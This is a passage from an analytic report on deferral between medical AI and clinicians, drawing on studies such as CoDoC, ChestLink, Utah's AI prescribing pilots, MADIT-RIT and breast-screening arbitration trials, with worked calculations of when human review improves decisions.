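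The cut-offs are hard to choose because few past cases have any particular score, and even fewer of those are cancers. An older method tries many pairs of cut-offs and keeps the pair that performs best on past cases. But if no past case scored between 0.30 and 0.36, a band performs the same wherever in that gap it ends, so past cases can't be used to choose between end points. CoDoC smooths the estimates so that each case also informs the scores near it, which gives the band definite edges. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two methods performed almost identically when they had plenty of past cases, but smoothing did better on a small American dataset.

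Their main test used British breast screening, where two readers read each mammogram and a third reading, known as arbitration, may settle the case. They fitted the deferral rule on 12,169 past cases, 243 of them cancers, and used another set to choose among candidate versions. They then applied it to the records of 25,856 other women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 414 of these women within 39 months.

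| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than double reading at equal detection, with 66% less clinician workload. The workload figure matches the fall from 2.1 readings to 0.7, but the specificities in the table imply a drop in false positives closer to 20%, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%. This is still a large gain given the lower workload.

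The result for a single reader is less convincing. Dvijotham and colleagues describe this arrangement as more accurate than double reading, at 15% of one reader's workload. But it found 64.4% of the cancers, compared with 67.6% for double reading, a difference of about 13 women among the 414. Whether fewer false alarms make up for that depends on M. At the weight this report's biopsy example gives a missed cancer, missing 13 would be as bad as performing about 250 needless procedures.

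Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on tuberculosis, and the results show when deferral doesn't help. They took chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and used half to fit the rule and half to test it. Five commercial systems and a group of radiologists had each judged who needed a sputum test. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of the systems but brought no improvement for the two strongest. The researchers then let the rule use up to ten separate bands and fitted it directly to the test cases, which gave it an unfair advantage, but it still barely improved on the software alone. The radiologists were less sensitive and less specific than either of the two strongest systems, and the scores could not be used to identify the cases where the radiologists would have done better.

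All of this evidence is retrospective. The clinicians' opinions came from old records, and nobody used CoDoC's advice to direct a real patient's care. A radiologist who knows that the software has deferred a case may read the image differently from one working through an ordinary list. The follow-up was also less invasive than a biopsy. A positive result meant a recall in the mammogram study and a sputum test in the tuberculosis study. CoDoC is good evidence that past data can show where human review helps, but it hasn't shown that software should order biopsies.

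### Sending advice along with the case

A system that defers a case can hand over the image alone or include a suggested answer. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a language model that reads spinal scan reports and defers uncertain cases with a suggested answer and the main reason for and against it. They tested it with 20 biomedical researchers, none of them a specialist in spinal disorders, on its 30 least certain predictions. Each participant answered first without help and saw the guidance only if their answer differed from the model's. Every participant became more accurate with guidance, and whether they changed their minds depended on whether the model was right. Under this design, participants had no chance to correct answers that both they and the model got wrong.

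However, AI advice doesn't always help clinicians. Sun and colleagues therefore give the system three choices: decide alone, defer to a clinician without advice, or defer with AI guidance. They tested this on Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI assistance. The task was to judge whether each of 14 findings, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, was present. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers and treated them as one expert's.

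Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on two larger sets of X-rays, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. These have real radiologists' readings but none made with AI guidance, so the researchers simulated both the AI's answers and the guided readings. They started from the correct answers and flipped some of them, at rates chosen to resemble the pattern in Collab-CXR.

| Accuracy | Collab-CXR | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
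|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Radiologists with AI guidance | 92.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary deferral | 92.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Deferral with optional guidance | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, the system with three choices deferred about 38% of cases and made about a third as many errors as guided radiologists. Ordinary deferral was no better than the AI alone, and Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted because the dataset has so few images. The results on the two larger datasets depend partly on how realistic the simulated guidance is.

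Another reason not to read the 97.5% as success at spotting uncertain patients is that a version of the system that knew only which finding was in question, and nothing about the X-ray or the AI's answer, did just as well. That version has learned which findings to send to the AI and which to a person, which is useful, but it has to route every question about fractures the same way, so it cannot tell a borderline fracture from an obvious one. Accuracy also counts a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, so a hospital would need to repeat the work with its own values for U and M before using it for biopsies.

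### Delegating a defined class of cases

A hospital can also decide in advance which kinds of case the software may handle alone. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose what they call autonomous decision support. The software acts alone for some patients and advises a clinician on the rest, with defined delegation criteria determining which patients are in each group. They apply the criteria to a tool used in histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. They expect this approach to perform better overall than current teamwork between clinicians and AI, and think it may reduce the time spent on review.

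An explicit criterion has a practical advantage over a band fitted to old data, because a head of department can read it and object to it. A criterion for biopsies would have to be more specific than "straightforward cases". The calculation above suggests that it would have to cover the range of probabilities in which the software may act, the patients for whom somebody has checked the software's calibration, and evidence that a clinician would do no better in that range.

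Pathology lends itself naturally to this division. Graham (2023) describes a tool for colon biopsies that can screen out normal samples and support the pathologist's decision on abnormal ones. The patient has already had the invasive procedure, so the software determines whether a person needs to look at the result.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has gone furthest in automating clear cases. When it classifies a chest X-ray as normal with high certainty, it writes the report without a radiologist. All other X-rays go to a radiologist. Oxipit describes it as the first medical imaging application approved by regulators to make diagnoses autonomously, based on a European CE Class IIb certificate. According to Sectra's *Oxipit*, the product launched in 2022, and the imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026.

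A Danish group led by Louis Plesner tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients (Morton, 2023, *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, AuntMinnie). Specialist radiologists judged 429 of the X-rays normal, and ChestLink cleared 120 of those, or 28%. It recognised 99.1% of the abnormal ones. According to Oxipit's account of a preprint, researchers in Finland ran it on 9,579 X-rays from primary care and found a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* evaluates a similar product on 522 X-rays, of which only 64 were abnormal.

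A patient who gets an automatic all-clear needs to know how often such an all-clear is wrong, which even a sensitivity above 99% does not measure. The table gives this rate, calculated from the published figures with rounding.

| Test | Share abnormal | Sensitivity | X-rays cleared | Abnormal among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestLink, Denmark | 72% | 99.1% | about 130 | about 10 (1 in 13) |
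| ChestLink, Finland | 52% | 99.8% | about 1,700 | about 10 (1 in 170) |
| Similar product | 12% | 97% | 348 | 2 (1 in 174) |

Many of the Danish patients were seriously ill, so most of their X-rays were abnormal. ChestLink cleared few of them, and even a small miss rate made a fair share of those clearances wrong. The similar product missed a larger share of abnormal X-rays, but its error rate per cleared X-ray was about the same as ChestLink's in Finland because most of its patients were healthy. Some misses are harmless, such as an unreported old rib fracture. Still, a delegation criterion that sets only a minimum sensitivity would allow ChestLink in both countries, even though a cleared X-ray was thirteen times as likely to be wrong in Denmark as in Finland.

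The savings vary as well. Oxipit claims that ChestLink may automate 15–40% of a department's daily reporting. The Danish figure for correctly cleared X-rays was only 7.8% of the total, while the Finnish one works out at nearly 18%. Before switching on automatic reports, the company analyses a customer's past X-rays to see how many the software could have cleared with high certainty. This is sensible because the results depend so much on the patients.

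Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, raise two further problems. First, "normal" has no agreed definition, since an X-ray that is unremarkable for an old man with chronic lung disease would be worrying in a healthy woman of twenty. Second, a normal image doesn't always mean the patient can go home. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows. Rules in Britain currently require a human to sign every report, so ChestLink cannot work autonomously there.

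### Clearing patients and booking procedures

ChestLink automates only clear negatives, while CoDoC, in its simulations, also acted on clear positives. A hospital can automate either kind of case without the other, but procedures are booked automatically only if it automates clear positives.

Clearing negatives saves most of the work in a screening programme because most people who attend are healthy. In the English records, about 16 women per 1,000 had cancer, and 48 were recalled after double reading. An automatic all-clear could apply to many of the other 952, while automatic booking could apply only to some of the 48. The AITIC breast-screening trial has tested automatic clearance of low-risk mammograms on real patients.

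A hospital that clears negatives automatically has to add the later check that would otherwise be missing. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the software called normal. The sample has to be large, because at the Finnish error rate a radiologist who rechecked 500 cleared X-rays would expect to find about three mistakes, too few to show reliably whether the rate had doubled.

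Automatic booking of clear positives carries less risk of a hidden error, but it also gains less. For a woman with a 50% risk of cancer, the illustrative figures give an expected loss of 0.5 for a biopsy and about 1.6 for deferring to the stronger reviewer. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption that the reviewer would dismiss 15% of cancers even at this level of risk. In practice, a radiologist who saw the score would hardly ever cancel the biopsy. If the radiologist always approved it, the expected loss from deferring would fall to 0.6, and the remaining difference of 0.1 would come from the time spent on the review.

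A hospital can therefore let software close the clearest negatives and still have a clinician decide on every biopsy, adding little work beyond the reviews. This meets the demand for human control of invasive steps, but not the AMA's wider policy, which also covers decisions to close a case. Patients whose scores fall just below the review band are the most exposed, because a small error in the predicted probability is enough to clear them when they should have been reviewed.

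## The case for acting without clinician review

A hospital that automates only the clear cases assumes that a clinician will do better than the software on the rest. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in JAMA in August 2026, challenges this assumption. It is by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and his son Neal Khosla, who runs a virtual primary-care company. They argue that once software is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who checks its work will tend to make the results worse. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), they expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

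### The evidence behind the essay

The essay covers five tasks: taking a history, making a diagnosis, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics describes several of the studies the essay relies on. In one, physicians compared Google's conversational system AMIE with doctors across 159 simulated consultations, and rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaints 97% of the time and the doctors 50%. In another, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.

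These studies compare software alone with doctors alone, so they can't show what happens when a doctor reviews the software's answer. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) reports a more relevant result, in which GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians using GPT-4. Emanuel and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that found the same general pattern. They think doctors often reject good advice because they distrust algorithms, and that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skill they need to check it.

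Most of this evidence comes from simulated encounters, as the essay acknowledges. The essay also cites a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, for example on cases with atypical features, and notes that AI systems can behave unpredictably under adversarial testing. It attributes the shortage of real-world trials partly to liability and payment rules that assume a doctor is in charge.

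The essay makes an exception for radiology. According to epocrates, it argues that people and AI still work best together there, because AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians. The woman with the 5% breast lesion therefore falls outside the essay's main claim, at least for now.

Both Khoslas have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Curai keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, the oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. He finds it plausible that doctors sometimes do harm by overriding AI. The conflict of interest is a good reason to check how the authors chose their studies, but it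 doesn't refute the argument.

### Replies from physicians

Critics mostly dispute whether good results in simulations will carry over to patients. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that the claim "remains unproven". Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, warns that better performance on measurable steps may not make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care in which an AI assistant improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. Because that trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, it is stronger evidence against trusting process measures than against autonomy.

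Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees with much of the essay. He accepts that AI will often beat doctors once somebody has selected the relevant facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. But he doubts that patients know which facts to mention. He cites an Oxford experiment in which about 1,200 volunteers read medical scenarios and played the patient in conversations with chatbots. The chatbots identified the condition only 34% of the time, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*.

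Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered him in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, published by Wachter (2026). They object that the volunteers were describing somebody else's symptoms, and that a person with the worst headache of her life would not call it merely "bad". They also point to a study of 461 real visits in which software interviewed each patient online and suggested a treatment. A physician with access to the suggestion then saw the patient and made the final recommendation. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the software's.

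This is the best kind of evidence in the essay because it involves real patients and doctors who had the software's advice. But Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the patients had simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary, and that the experts who judged the recommendations were not blinded. The software also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. The comparison therefore left out the least certain cases, which a hospital would be most likely to send to a clinician.

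### Errors corrected and correct decisions overturned

The essay's central claim can be expressed as a formula. Let e be the share of the algorithm's decisions that are wrong. Let c be the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and v the share of correct decisions that reviewers overturn. Review changes accuracy by

ce − v(1 − e).

It improves accuracy when ce > v(1 − e), which rearranges to

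e > v / (c + v).

If reviewers fix half of the algorithm's errors and overturn 5% of its correct decisions, review improves accuracy only when the algorithm is wrong in more than about 9% of cases (0.05/0.55). At an error rate of 10%, reviewers would fix 50 errors and introduce 45 in 1,000 cases, a gain of 0.5 percentage points in accuracy. At 4%, they would fix 20 and introduce 48, a loss of 2.8 points.

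Emanuel gave Southwick a more extreme example, an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. In every 2,000 cases, the same reviewers would fix one error and introduce about 100. To avoid adding more errors than they fix, they would have to overturn no more than about one correct decision in 2,000. People who see that the software is nearly always right might become that cautious, but they might also stop catching its errors.

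Better software makes review less useful if c and v stay the same. But review is not necessarily harmful when the software is more accurate than the doctor. Suppose, however, that a doctor ignores the software and substitutes her own answers, with an error rate of h and mistakes unrelated to the software's. On a yes-or-no decision, she corrects a share 1 − h of the software's errors and overturns a share h of its correct answers. The break-even point is then h/(1 − h + h) = h, so her review helps only if she is more accurate than the software.

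Even a doctor who is much worse than the software at reading images could improve its decisions if she overrode them only when the record contained something the software lacked, such as an old mammogram showing the same lesion. Suppose this approach corrects 20% of errors and overturns 0.5% of correct decisions. The break-even error rate then falls to about 2.4%, so review would improve on an algorithm with a 4% error rate.

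Pressure on the reviewer can change both rates. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool has flagged it as highly suspicious. If she overrides the tool, she has to document and justify her decision not to biopsy. A reviewer under that pressure may let a needless biopsy go ahead even when she recognises the mistake. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that hospitals cannot rely on the clinician as a failsafe. Removing her wouldn't prevent the needless biopsy either, so their conclusion doesn't imply that the software should act alone.

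### Why averages mislead in borderline cases

An algorithm with a low average error rate can still be wrong often near the threshold, where the error rate on each side is highest. For women whose lesions have a cancer risk just below a 5% biopsy threshold, waiting leaves a cancer untreated in about one case in twenty. Such errors almost disappear far below the threshold. Above it, needless biopsies become rarer as the risk rises.

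Suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 cases, of which 900 are clear and 100 are borderline. It is wrong in 2% of the clear cases and 22% of the borderline ones, or 4% overall. The reviewers again fix half the errors and overturn 5% of the correct decisions.

| Cases | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Net change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 clear | 18 | 9 | 44 | −35 |
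| 100 borderline | 22 | 11 | 4 | +7 |
| All 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 48 | −28 |

A trial in which doctors reviewed every case would show that review made the software's decisions worse, even though reviewing only the borderline cases would have improved them. A hospital that read only the overall result might abolish review. Studies like those in the essay therefore need to report results at each level of predicted risk before a hospital can use them to decide which cases to review.

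As with the deferral band, the advantage disappears if borderline cases are also much harder for people. If reviewers corrected 30% of the borderline errors and overturned 20% of the correct decisions, they would fix about 7 errors and introduce about 16.

Counting errors also overlooks that some do more harm than others. Suppose a missed cancer is as bad as 19 needless biopsies, as in the earlier examples. Reviewers who cancel 280 needless biopsies and 20 that would have found cancer add 260 correct decisions on balance. But the 20 missed cancers do as much harm as 380 needless biopsies, so patients are worse off. Other reviewers might find 3 cancers that the software missed and order 40 needless biopsies. They would make 37 fewer correct decisions than the software, but patients would be better off, because missing the 3 cancers would have been as bad as 57 needless biopsies.

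The unequal harms of the two possible errors also support letting software act on borderline predictions. Biopsy and waiting have the same expected harm at the threshold, so a wrong choice close to it does little harm. If the software closes the case of a woman whose risk it puts just below 5%, and her true risk is 7%, waiting has an expected harm equal to 1.33 needless biopsies, compared with 0.93 for a biopsy. The mistake therefore adds the expected harm of 0.4 needless biopsies. At a true risk of 50%, the same mistake would add the expected harm of 9.

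This argument works only if the reviewer has nothing to add. New information is most valuable at the threshold, so the argument fails if she can find an old mammogram or order an ultrasound. The software's mistakes there do little harm, which limits the damage from acting automatically but doesn't show that acting automatically is the best choice.

### What software already does alone

Regulators have allowed software to act alone mainly where its decisions do little immediate harm. The best-known case is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR for this screening in 2018. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in twelve months.

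In the trial behind the authorisation, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of about 91%. If 100 of 1,000 people with diabetes had the condition, the system would refer about 87 of them, along with roughly 80 people who did not have it. A needless referral leads to an eye examination, and the specialist makes an independent assessment before any laser treatment or injection. The 13 or so people the system missed would not be checked again until their next screening, so repeating the screening every year is an important part of the system's safety.

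Other software changes treatment within limits a clinician has set. The FDA cleared UpDoc in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. Clinicians choose its targets as well as its limits, and it may withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. A wrong dose of insulin can be dangerous, so the limits provide some of the protection that case-by-case review would.

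### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further by temporarily setting aside rules that would require a licensed prescriber. Its first such pilot, which began in 2026, lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that doctors have already written. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system can act alone, and then about 10% at random. The Spokesman-Review reported that people were still overseeing the system's decisions a few months into the pilot.

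Utah's medical licensing board wanted Doctronic's pilot suspended. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter of concern in April, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state continued the pilot but removed two drugs from the list (HealthDay, 2026).

In October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began using AI in Utah to write new prescriptions for acne. HealthDay describes how patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne, chooses among eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Physicians check its work in three stages:

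| Stage | Prescriptions | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 patients | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| 2 | Next 400 patients | Weekly, after prescriptions have gone out |
| 3 | All later patients | At least 10%, checked once a month |

Clinician review, as defined here, ends after the first stage, because in the later stages a physician sees the prescription too late to stop it. Even so, this permissive pilot still sends unclear cases to a doctor. It covers only adults with mild to moderate acne, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the exclusions. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla must refer patients who fall outside its criteria, and cases that raise concerns, to a doctor, and that physicians also review cases the system escalates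 as uncertain.

The early reviews can reveal common problems but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 0.6% if they find none in the first 500. Once Nolla reaches the third stage, if reviewers check only the minimum, a serious error that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions has about a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample. The company must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, but that helps only if patients or doctors notice them.

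The pilot is also a poor test of the essay's claim. Nolla has to report how often its software agrees with the reviewing physicians, and it says the two agreed in more than 96% of cases in its internal tests. If doctors' decisions are the standard, every disagreement counts against the software, even when the software is right. To show that the software prescribes better than doctors, researchers would have to compare how well patients' acne clears and how many side effects they have.

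The experiment Utah has allowed is weak support for automating the decision to biopsy, because the likely harm is red or peeling skin and a patient can stop using the cream. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also states that its agreements are not endorsements of a company's technology.

### Automatic invasive action

No deployed system appears to book an invasive procedure on an algorithm's output alone. Such a system would most likely be found in emergency heart attack treatment, because electrocardiogram machines have long produced automatic readings and more heart muscle dies every minute an artery stays blocked. Software can detect a likely heart attack and alert the team, but in ordinary practice a paramedic, emergency physician or cardiologist still decides whether to activate the catheter laboratory, where doctors open the artery.

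Implantable defibrillators deliver treatment without clinician review. A clinician decides to implant the device and programs it. The device then monitors the patient's heartbeat, and if the rate stays above a set limit for a set time, it delivers rapid pacing or an electric shock to restore a normal rhythm. Some of the rhythms it treats can kill within minutes, so a clinician could not review each one first.

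Needless treatment was common under doctors' usual settings. Arthur Moss and colleagues tested alternatives in the MADIT-RIT trial, reported in *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming* (2012). They randomly assigned 1,500 patients with no history of dangerous ventricular rhythms to one of three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years.

| Setting | When the device acted (beats per minute) | Patients given needless therapy | Patients who died |
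|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199, or 1 second at 200 or more | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 5% | 4.3% |

The stricter trigger cut needless therapy by about four-fifths and roughly halved deaths. The delayed trigger reduced needless therapy almost as much, but its lower death rate could have been due to chance. Most of the therapy avoided was pacing, although needless shocks also fell. Devices with the new settings also treated fewer genuine ventricular rhythms, apparently because many of them stopped on their own during the extra seconds of waiting.

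Patients in MADIT-RIT did better because researchers changed the rule for when defibrillators act automatically, without adding a clinician to each decision. A hospital that automated biopsy bookings might likewise gain more from testing its threshold than from having a radiologist approve every order. But a defibrillator has only seconds to act, while a woman with a small breast lesion can usually wait a day for someone to look at her old mammogram. MADIT-RIT was also a randomised trial that measured deaths, and nobody has comparable evidence for booking biopsies automatically.

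## Does clinician review improve borderline decisions?

Most of the direct evidence comes from breast screening, because disputed mammograms there get another reading, called arbitration. Some British centres arbitrate only when the two readers disagree, and others do so whenever either reader wants to recall the woman. Arbitration resembles clinician review of a borderline prediction, since competent readers differ about the case and the arbitrators can change the decision before the woman hears of it. The stakes are lower, though, because a recall only sometimes leads to a biopsy.

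### Arbitration when one reader is software

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied arbitration when software replaces one of the two readers. They took past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres and analysed 45,602 after exclusions. Google made the software, and several of the researchers work there. For each woman, they kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. Wherever the centre's own rules then called for arbitration, a pair drawn from 22 accredited readers reviewed the case afresh. The pair saw the current mammogram, any from the previous round, the first reader's notes, and any boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, but not the AI's scores. For comparison, the same 22 readers also arbitrated cases from the original arrangement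 with two human readers. None of these decisions affected a patient's care.

Doctors diagnosed cancer in 723 of the women within 39 months of the mammogram. The original screening found 352 of these cancers, 136 were diagnosed between screenings (interval cancers), and 235 were found at the next screening round three years later. The sensitivities below look poor because they include cancers diagnosed long after the mammogram, and readers can't be expected to find all of those on the original image.

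| Who decides on recall | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two human readers | 55.7% | 91.3% |
| Two human readers, then arbitration | 48.0% | 96.5% |
| Either the first reader or the AI | 65.4% | 88.2% |
| First reader and AI, then arbitration | 49.2% | 96.8% |

The last two rows show how arbitration changed the decisions of the first reader and the AI. Specificity rose by 8.6 percentage points, which means about 3,860 fewer needless recalls among the 44,879 women without cancer. Sensitivity fell by 16.2 points, which means that about 117 of the 723 women with cancer were no longer recalled. The arbitrators therefore avoided roughly 33 needless recalls for each woman with cancer who was no longer recalled. With two human readers, the same calculation gives about 2,330 needless recalls avoided and 56 women with cancer no longer recalled, or 42 to 1.

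Whether 33 to 1 is a good exchange depends on how much worse a delayed cancer is than a needless recall, the same kind of ratio that sets the action threshold. But the figures do show that the arbitrators were doing more than applying a stricter standard at random. Of all the women whom the first reader or the AI flagged, about 8% had cancer. Among those the arbitrators cleared, it was 2.9%, and among those finally recalled, 20%. Reviewers who added nothing would have left both groups at about 8%. (At one of the centres, women flagged by both the reader and the AI skipped arbitration and went straight to recall, so the arbitrators don't deserve quite all the credit for the 20%.)

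After arbitration, the pathway with the AI performed almost the same as the pathway with two human readers. Warren and colleagues tested whether it was no more than five percentage points worse on either measure, and it easily met that standard. The AI had flagged many cancers early, but arbitration removed nearly all of this advantage. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI picked out 32% of the interval cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%.

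### The cancers that arbitrators let go

Not all of the 117 cancers were missed chances for earlier diagnosis. Based on the percentages Warren and colleagues give for each type, the original screening found about 24, about 32 were interval cancers, and about 61 were found at the next round. An interval cancer may have been too small or too faint to confirm at the time, so a recall might have ended with normal scans and a reassured patient.

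The AI had also marked some of the wrong tissue. It had flagged 93 of the overruled cancers, and the first reader alone had flagged the rest. Experts had recorded the tumour's location in 84 of those 93 women. In 36 of them, the AI's boxes were in the wrong place. In 24 it had marked only the tumour, and in 20 it had marked the tumour and healthy tissue. The last 4 women had more than one cancer, and the AI had found one of them. A radiologist who recalls a woman to examine the wrong spot may find the tumour by luck, but may also wrongly reassure her. If all 36 of those recalls would have found nothing, the arbitrators gave up about 81 useful recalls, and the exchange improves to about 48 to 1.

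Earlier mammograms are the most obvious information an arbitrator can add, since this AI doesn't analyse them. Of the 93 overruled cancers, 75% had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated with the AI's input. When one was available, the readers said it had changed their decision in about two-thirds of cases. An unchanged shadow is usually benign, but some cancers grow slowly, and the old image probably misled the readers in at least some of these women. This weakens the argument that more information improves review. It doesn't show that earlier mammograms do harm on balance, because they may also have helped the arbitrators dismiss many of the AI's false alarms.

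Of the 3,124 women without cancer whom the AI flagged, the arbitrators correctly overruled it for 2,307. They also overruled it for 93 women who did have cancer, so they corrected about 25 wrong flags for each right one they overturned. By subtraction, they also cleared around 1,550 women without cancer and two dozen with cancer whom only the first reader had flagged. About 3.9% of the women cleared after an AI flag had cancer, against 1.5% of those cleared after a flag from the first reader alone. The arbitrators might have caught more cancers for the same number of recalls if they had given somewhat more weight to the AI's flags and somewhat less to the first reader's.

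The AI's boxes around healthy tissue may have made it harder for arbitrators to trust its correct ones. On the cancers where arbitrators overruled it, the AI drew an average of 1.27 boxes around healthy tissue, compared with 0.52 across all the women with cancer. A reader who sees one box on an obvious skin fold has a reason to doubt the next, even when it surrounds a tumour. Better software might narrow this gap without any change in the reviewers. Warren and colleagues suggest that showing a confidence value for each box could help.

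### The same software without a reviewer

None of the four rows in the table shows what would happen if the AI alone decided which women to recall. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), provides most of the missing evidence. It tested the same version of the software on 115,973 women at five British services, including the two in London. Overall, the AI found 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first reader, but its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%.

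At the two London centres its sensitivity was 61%, and the 3,124 false alarms put its specificity there at 93.0%. This allows a rough comparison between automatic recall and recall after arbitration:

| London centres | Women with cancer recalled | Women recalled needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | about 440 | about 3,120 |
| First reader and AI, then arbitration | about 355 | about 1,440 |

The AI alone would have recalled about 85 more women with cancer and about 1,700 more without it, or about 20 needless recalls for each extra cancer. Programme managers who think a delayed cancer diagnosis is worse than 20 needless recalls could conclude that they should drop the human readers.

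This comparison counts an AI flag as a success even when it marks the wrong place. At these centres the AI flagged 27% of interval cancers and 29% of next-round cancers, but it marked the tumour in only 16% and 15%. Most of the extra 85 women belong to these two groups, so the number whose cancers doctors would have found sooner is probably much smaller than 85. The comparison also disadvantages the AI in one respect, because a hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the AI's cut-off. Isolating what the reviewers contribute would require comparing arbitration with the AI at a stricter cut-off that recalls the same number of women.

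Clinician review also protects patients from a badly set cut-off. Comparisons on old data miss this benefit when the cut-off has already been tuned. Kelly and colleagues ran the software on new patients as well, at 12 London sites where its output had no effect on care. They had chosen the cut-offs from older mammograms, and the AI at first flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers reset the cut-offs after about two weeks, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. If the software had been sending out the recall letters, about one woman in eight or nine would have been recalled in those first weeks. Arbitrators would have stopped most of these recalls, but they would have had far more cases to review.

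### Recalls after an AI flag and after a radiologist's flag

In ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective trial in Stockholm, two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram separately. If any of them flagged a case, it went to a consensus discussion, where radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) examines which flags the radiologists acted on in the 5,489 cases that reached this discussion, out of 54,991 women.

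| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers found among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

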